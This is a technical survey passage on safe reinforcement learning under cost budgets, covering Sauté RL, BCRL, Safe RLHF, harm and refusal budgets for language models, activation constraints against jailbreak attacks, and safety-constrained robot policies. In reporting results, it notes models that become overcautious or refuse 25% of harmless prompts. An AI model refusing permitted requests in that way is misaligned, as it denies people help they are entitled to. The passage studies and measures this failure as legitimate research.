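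The agent needs to know the remaining budget because the right action can depend on how much it has already used. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of two routes that cross in a hazardous area. Either route stays within budget, but switching routes at the crossing exceeds it. A robot that knows only its position can't tell which way to go to stay within budget. When the researchers hid the remaining budget in the double-pendulum task, the agent became overcautious and left much of its budget unused.

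Sauté RL works as a wrapper around the environment, so it can be combined with many training algorithms. In a simpler pendulum task with a budget of 30, three algorithms with the wrapper stayed within budget in every test run, while Lagrangian methods and CPO did not. The paper describes these policies as safe "with probability one", but each result is based on 500 test runs. Even if the runs were independent, zero violations in 500 would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. In Safety Gym, a few runs went over budget.

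### One policy for many budgets

The budget is the starting value of $z$, so a user can change it without retraining the agent. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The policies did about as well as those trained for these budgets, apart from a few violations. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 gave better control.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also put the budget in the state, but they limit the expected excess over it:

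$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - b)\big] \le 0$$

where $C$ is the cost of a run and $b$ is the budget. Taken literally, this again allows no overspending in any run, because an excess can never be negative and so nothing can offset it. In practice they allow a small tolerance. They compared this limit with an ordinary limit on average cost, in a task where a car has to reach a goal. The budget was 25, and all four policies could see how much of it remained.

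| Limit used in training | Budgets in training | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average cost | 0 to 30 | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess over budget | 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Excess over budget | 0 to 30 | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

With a limit on the average, about a third of the runs went over budget, often by a lot, so letting the policy see its remaining budget was not enough to keep individual runs within it. The limit on excess helped far more. The more flexible policy, trained for many budgets, overspent in 9.4% of runs, compared with 0.7% for the one trained only for a budget of 25, but it also earned more reward, so some users might still prefer it.

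### Starting with a strict budget

The follow-up paper by Sootla and colleagues introduces Simmer, which starts training with a strict budget and relaxes it in stages. The researchers had noticed that lower budgets led to smaller bursts of violations early in training. In Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

A fixed schedule can't respond if the agent starts to exceed its budget, so Simmer also has two automatic versions. One adjusts the budget with a controller like the one Stooke and colleagues used for the penalty weight. The other learns by trial and error whether to raise, keep or lower the budget. In the pendulum task, both reduced the number of training runs that exceeded the limit, though neither prevented an initial burst of violations.

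The researchers combined Simmer with the PID method and tested the combination on Safety Gym's goal, button and push tasks. The combination earned about as much reward as PID alone and generally had lower costs during training. After careful tuning, PID alone clearly beat the older methods on these tasks. But it did badly at navigation in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, so tuning and implementation may matter as much as the choice of method.

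### Ruling out actions the budget cannot cover

Sauté RL punishes the agent for overspending and relies on it to learn foresight. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, work out in advance which actions the remaining budget can cover. Their method, BCRL, first ignores the reward and estimates $Q_C^*(s,a)$, the lowest expected future cost that is possible after taking action $a$ in state $s$. With a remaining budget of $\delta$, the agent may take only actions with

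$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$$

It then maximises reward among these actions, without a Lagrange multiplier.

Subtracting each cost from the budget works if the environment is fully predictable, but not if it is random. Suppose the agent has 12 units left and considers a zero-cost action that leads to one of two states with equal probability. Finishing costs nothing from the first state and at least 20 units from the second. The lowest expected cost is 10, so the action is allowed. If the agent reaches the second state, it needs 20 units but has only 12, and no action is allowed.

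Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently:

$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

where $V_C^*(s')$ is the lowest expected cost from the new state. Without discounting, the agent in the example gets a budget of 22 after the bad outcome and 2 after the good one. The average is still 12 and the agent always has an allowed action, but an unlucky run can cost 22 or more. The method's guarantee thus covers expected cost, as in an ordinary CMDP, even though the budget changes at every step.

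BCRL learns only from recorded data. Its average cost was within the limit on all 38 benchmark tasks, which none of the four other methods with adjustable budgets achieved, and it had the best results on 16 of them. Costs varied widely around these averages. In one button-pressing task, the mean was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10.

The researchers also trained the agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. In simulated heavy traffic, its ship came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of runs, compared with 30% for the human captains in the data. It reached its destination in 88% of runs. Another method cut close encounters to 11%, but its ship never arrived. The other ships in the simulation repeated their recorded routes, so the test doesn't show how real crews would react to the agent.

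### Harm during learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may have to cause harm before it can learn to avoid it. In the server example, the Lagrangian method used plan A for the first nine rounds. If each round had been 1,000 runs on real servers, the agent would have destroyed needed files about 180 times before it changed its plan. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy can exceed the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting, and recommends separate safeguards for physical systems during training and use.

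Published comparisons can understate violations during training. Belouadah and colleagues count how often a method breaks the safety limit during training, but only after the first 30% of training. Sauté RL does not address violations during training. According to the Simmer paper, the first burst of violations is unavoidable unless the agent has some prior knowledge of its environment.

Training language-model agents in simulators or on recorded data avoids new harm, but a simulated server may lack the files that somebody needs on a real one. Records of past work contain few disasters, so an agent that learns from them has little evidence about which actions cause them.

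### When the cost is wrong

All these methods limit the cost that the designer defines, and a wrong definition can make the safer plan look worse. Suppose the designer gives the loss of needed files a cost of 10 instead of 100. Plan A's expected cost falls from 2 to 0.2, while plan B's falls only to 1.009, because most of plan B's cost comes from the small, certain cost of archiving. Plan A now has the higher value and the lower recorded cost, so the agent always deletes at once. Plan A's recorded cost is far below the limit of 1.5, so the Lagrange multiplier drops to zero, even though the plan's true expected cost is 2.

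A single limit on the sum of different harms can also hide how much of each it allows. In one Safety Gymnasium task, the single cost combines entering hazardous areas, touching vases and knocking them about. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a version of their agent with a separate budget for each. When they relaxed only the budget for hazards, the cost from hazards rose from 2.7 to 5.9, while the costs from vases hardly changed. Separating the harms didn't reduce the agent's return. With a budget of 15 for each kind of harm, it had a return of 14.2 and a total cost of 12.5, while the version with a single budget had a return of 12.5 and a cost of 17.2.

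### Guarantees and neural networks

The proofs behind these methods assume exact values or policies that a neural network can only approximate. The proof for CPO uses the true average cost of the current policy, the proof for Sauté RL uses the best possible policy under an infinite penalty, and the proof for BCRL uses the true lowest future cost of every action. If BCRL's estimate is too low, the agent may take an action whose true future cost exceeds its budget.

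Rare disasters are especially hard to estimate. In a batch of 100 runs with plan A, there is a 13% chance that no needed files are lost. The measured cost is then zero, so the Lagrangian method lowers the multiplier on cost when it should raise it. CSPO has a further weakness because its correction depends on an estimate of how the cost changes with the policy. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate becomes noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly.

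Stronger guarantees exist for small problems. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the accumulated violation to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the budget, but use a bounded penalty instead of an infinite one. They prove that, with high probability, the total violation over $T$ steps grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Low costs at some steps can still offset violations at others. The proof also requires finitely many states and actions, with known rewards and costs. For more general policies, such as neural networks, earlier proofs include an error that can grow in proportion to $T$, so the average violation per step may never reach zero, however long the agent learns.

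## Training language models and robots under a safety budget

To train a language model under a CMDP, researchers must define states, actions and costs for text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) treats every token as a step. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text to form the new state. Most training methods use a coarser version, in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is one action, and a scorer assigns a cost to the finished response. Each run then has only one step, so the budget limits the average cost over many responses, not harm that builds up during a long task.

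*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine a CMDP with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chat models on people's preferences. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero but could not guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Because harmless responses have negative costs, very harmless ones can offset a harmful one. After three rounds of Lagrangian training, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The method covered only single-turn conversations.

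### Two budgets and one scorer

*Safety as a Budget* sets its limits as rates, which are easier to interpret than an average cost. In the main experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters may help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A scorer reads each response and estimates the probability that it gives real help or that it refuses. Each budget has its own Lagrange multiplier, which follows the usual update rule but cannot rise above 10. The rule compares the budget $\varepsilon$ with $\hat g$, a running average of the scorer's probabilities, so a multiplier between 0 and 10 stops moving only when $\hat g = \varepsilon$. If the scorer's average is too high by $b$, the true rate $h$ at that point is

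$$h = \varepsilon - b$$

A scorer that overstates harm by 3 percentage points therefore turns a 10% budget into a 7% budget. The experiment had a much larger error. Its scorer, a small open model, estimated an average refusal rate of 18% on harmless training prompts when the true rate was 2%. With this 16-point bias, the multiplier could settle only at a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible, so it kept rising. This pushed the model to refuse less, although it hardly refused anything, and worked against the harm budget.

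The correction was an isotonic map, a step function that converts scores into observed frequencies without reversing their order. A larger language model labelled training responses, and 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to about one point. The map applies only to the penalty and the multiplier update. The basic reward uses the raw scores, because the map gives some responses with different raw scores the same value, and training relies on those differences.

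A second fault was in the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their spread. On a harmful prompt, a larger multiplier increases the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the multiplier cancels out. The fix was to scale the reward and the penalty separately before applying the multiplier. The table gives averages over three training runs, measured on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless prompts that look risky.

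| Training | Harmful answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer, ordinary scaling | 10.2% | – |
| Budgets, raw scorer, separate scaling | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer, separate scaling | 4.8% | 4.0% |

A further test distorted the probabilities of a second, better-calibrated scorer without changing how it ranked responses. When the probabilities were too high, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10, so the cap, rather than the budget, determined the result. When they were too low, both multipliers fell to zero, so the budget had no effect, and the harm rate was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the undistorted scorer.

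Even with a good scorer, the harm rate on new prompts can differ from the budget. In single runs with the second scorer, harm budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% led to rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. With the 20% budget, the model met the limit partway through training and the multiplier fell back to zero, so the result was almost the same as with no budget (12.2%). With the 5% budget, training ended before the model met the limit. The measured rate also depends on the judge. For one model trained with the corrected scorer, a text-only judge rated 7.1% of answers harmful, while a stricter judge that also received the images rated 12.6% harmful, which is over the budget. A human annotator agreed more closely with the text-only judge.

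Dai and colleagues found that none of seven fixed penalty weights matched their adjustable one. In *Safety as a Budget*, however, a fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the 10% budget, with a harm rate of 8.1%. A weight of 1.42, the value at which the multiplier had settled, gave a harm rate of 12.0%. Both weights came from running the budgeted training first.

### Limiting the share of bad cases

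Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a new task, can weaken its safe behaviour. A limit on the average loss of safety can hide serious damage on a few prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, therefore limit how many safety examples get noticeably worse. For each example, they compare the probability of the desired safe response before and after fine-tuning:

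$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

With their settings of $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the probability of the safe response may fall by more than about 9.5% on at most 5% of examples.

A count like this changes in jumps, so it gives training no direction in which to improve. Entesari and Fazlyab replace each 0 or 1 with the larger quantity $\max(0,\ 1 + 10(\Delta_i - \tau))$. At $\tau = 0.1$, this simplifies to $10\max(0, \Delta_i)$, and the condition becomes

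$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\Delta_i) \le 0.005$$

The tested method thus still limits an average, but improvements on some examples cannot offset losses on others. Any model that meets this new limit also meets the original one. The reverse is not true, since a loss of 1 on just 1% of the examples is enough to break the new limit.

Each training step follows the ordinary direction unless that would risk exceeding the limit, in which case the software adds the smallest correction that prevents it. The software recalculates the correction at every step, so no multiplier can build up and overshoot. The guarantee assumes exact values, but in real training the software estimates them from small batches. Calculating the correction roughly doubles the time per step.

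In the main test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The table first gives the share of 700 new harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, then accuracy on the task.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, sentiment | 35.0% / 94.0% | 54.6% / 97.3% | 34.0% / 95.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, mathematics | 35.0% / 17.0% | 63.7% / 63.3% | 36.0% / 26.7% |
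| Qwen 3.5 9B, mathematics | 54.6% / 25.0% | 68.1% / 30.0% | 54.8% / 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sentiment | 78.6% / 83.0% | 91.0% / 99.5% | 77.6% / 98.5% |

The limit kept harm close to its starting level in every case. It reduced accuracy only slightly on the easy sentiment task, but it prevented most of the smaller Qwen model's potential improvement in mathematics.

The starting level of safety was often poor. Before the main test, the researchers had trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, which raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 55.3% to 78.6%, according to the same classifier. A limit on deterioration preserves only the safety that the reference model already has, so Llama still gave harmful answers to more than three quarters of the prompts.

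### Safety constraints inside the model

Chen, As and Krause leave the model's weights alone and learn constraints on its activations. They collect activations from texts labelled safe or unsafe, and a small added network turns these into features $f$. Training then finds a set of flat boundaries, called facets, that enclose the safe examples:

$$\phi_k^\top f \le \xi_k \quad \text{for every facet } k$$

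The directions $\phi_k$ and thresholds $\xi_k$ are learned. Before the model generates each token, the software checks whether the features lie within the boundaries. If they don't, it looks for the smallest change to the activations that brings them back inside, and the model continues from the changed activations. The idea comes from CMDPs, but the method applies a yes-or-no check at each token and has no budget that an operator could set.

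For each of three models, the researchers trained the facets on texts from the three most effective attack methods and tested them on nine methods. The average attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26% for Llama 2 7B, from 55.77% to 3.25% for Ministral 8B, and from 27.57% to 11.81% for Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Under many attacks, however, the method made Ministral's answers incoherent, which can count as a successful defence.

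An ordinary neural network classified Ministral's texts slightly more accurately than the facets did (92.9% against 90.8%), but steering the model with it gave weaker protection. As with forecasts, better detection of danger did not make the intervention more effective.

### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one in simulated homes to find objects, pick them up and fetch them. Costs add up over the many steps of a run, as in the classical setting, and each violation adds 1. The hazards include getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that have gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. If a violation develops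 over several steps, the robot receives the cost at the last one, which makes it harder to learn which movement was at fault.

| Task | Success: FLaRe | Success: SafeVLA | Average cost: FLaRe | Average cost: SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Compared with FLaRe, an earlier method that trains for task success without a safety limit, SafeVLA cut total safety cost across the three tasks by 83.58%. It also succeeded slightly more often, so the safety gain did not come from inactivity. Yet a robot fetching an object still committed about eight violations per run. The formal problem sets a budget for each type of cost, but the training objective printed in the paper omits these budgets and, taken literally, pushes violations towards zero.

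*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing average safety cost tends to leave some violations or make robots too cautious. It estimates from images which situations are still safe, and trains the robot for reward inside this safe region and for recovery near its edge. Across five benchmarks, its safety cost was 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher. A vision-language model produces its safety labels by grading images against a rubric, so grading errors could shift the edge of the safe region. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead predicts future safety costs during training with a world model that generates video.

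### Adapting to a new task under a budget

Further training is not always possible when a robot faces a new task. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced a method of the same name in which the model adapts without changing its weights. Over repeated attempts, the model uses a growing record of its actions, rewards and costs to adjust its behaviour, and it should act more carefully when the user sets a smaller safety budget.

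Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained such models to imitate a teacher program that explores more when more budget is left. Like an agent trained with Sauté RL, the model receives its remaining budget at every step. Their method, A-Lag, adds a Lagrange multiplier that works during use. The software adjusts the probability of each action $a$ according to its predicted immediate cost $\hat c(a)$:

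$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\,e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$$

If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 0 and 1, a multiplier of 1 reduces the probability of the second from 50% to 27%. The multiplier starts at zero, rises after an attempt that exceeds the budget, and falls after one that stays below it.

The researchers tested A-Lag on unseen versions of five simulated tasks, with a random budget for each test. The table compares the same trained models with the multiplier switched off and on.

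| Task | Average budget | Average cost: off | Average cost: on | Over budget: off | Over budget: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a hidden goal | 8 | 3.64 | 3.45 | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Point robot, hidden hazards | 30 | 10.20 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car, hidden hazards | 30 | 14.28 | 11.80 | 20.1% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah, hidden speed limit | 7.5 | 3.89 | 3.59 | 18.2% | 15.8% |
| Ant, hidden speed limit | 7.5 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 21.0% | 18.4% |

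The average cost was far below the average budget in every task, yet 14% to 18% of attempts exceeded their budget even with the multiplier on. With the multiplier, the Ant robot exceeded its budget less often but by more, so its average cost rose. Kwon and colleagues point out that the method predicts only the cost of the next step and does not guarantee staying within the budget. It also learns from a violation only after it has happened.

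*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by filtering a fixed model's actions according to predicted future cost instead of immediate cost.

### Training compared with checks at run time

Once training has built a budget into a model's weights, changing it requires more training. *Safety as a Budget* needed a separate training run for each of its three harm budgets, and Entesari and Fazlyab's method would need another round of fine-tuning for a new limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and adjusting the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text. Kwon and colleagues' models take a new budget as input, but this works well only if training covered a range of budgets. In the two navigation tasks, models trained on only the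 largest starting budget reached the goal about half as often.

The easiest change to make at run time is a new instruction. Instructing the untrained base model in *Safety as a Budget* to decline harmful requests cut its harm rate to 5.0%, almost as low as with the best budgeted training. But the instructed model refused 25% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for the trained model, and an instruction offers no direct way to set either rate.

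On unfamiliar tasks, training under a safety budget can reduce harm without keeping it within the budget. *Safety as a Budget* tested its methods on HADES, a set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images, which it had not used in training. The best budgeted method lowered the harm rate from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above the 10% budget. The instruction did about as well, at 12.4%. Chen, As and Krause's run-time check also worked beyond its training data, since six of the nine attack methods in its test were new to it, but its protection was uneven, with a failure rate of 11.81% remaining for Qwen2.

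The methods differ in what operators can inspect. During budgeted training, a multiplier stuck at zero or at its cap may indicate a biased scorer, and a few hundred labelled responses can reveal the bias in advance. After training, the budget leaves no separate record of why the model gave a particular answer. *VLSA* (2025) similarly objects that SafeVLA has no explicit boundary that the robot must respect while it moves, and proposes a separate safety layer that needs no training. A-Lag exposes the remaining budget, the multiplier and the predicted cost of each action. The learned facets show which boundary a text crossed. Although the training labels were only "safe" or "unsafe", one facet responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying. Many other facets rarely responded to anything in the training data.
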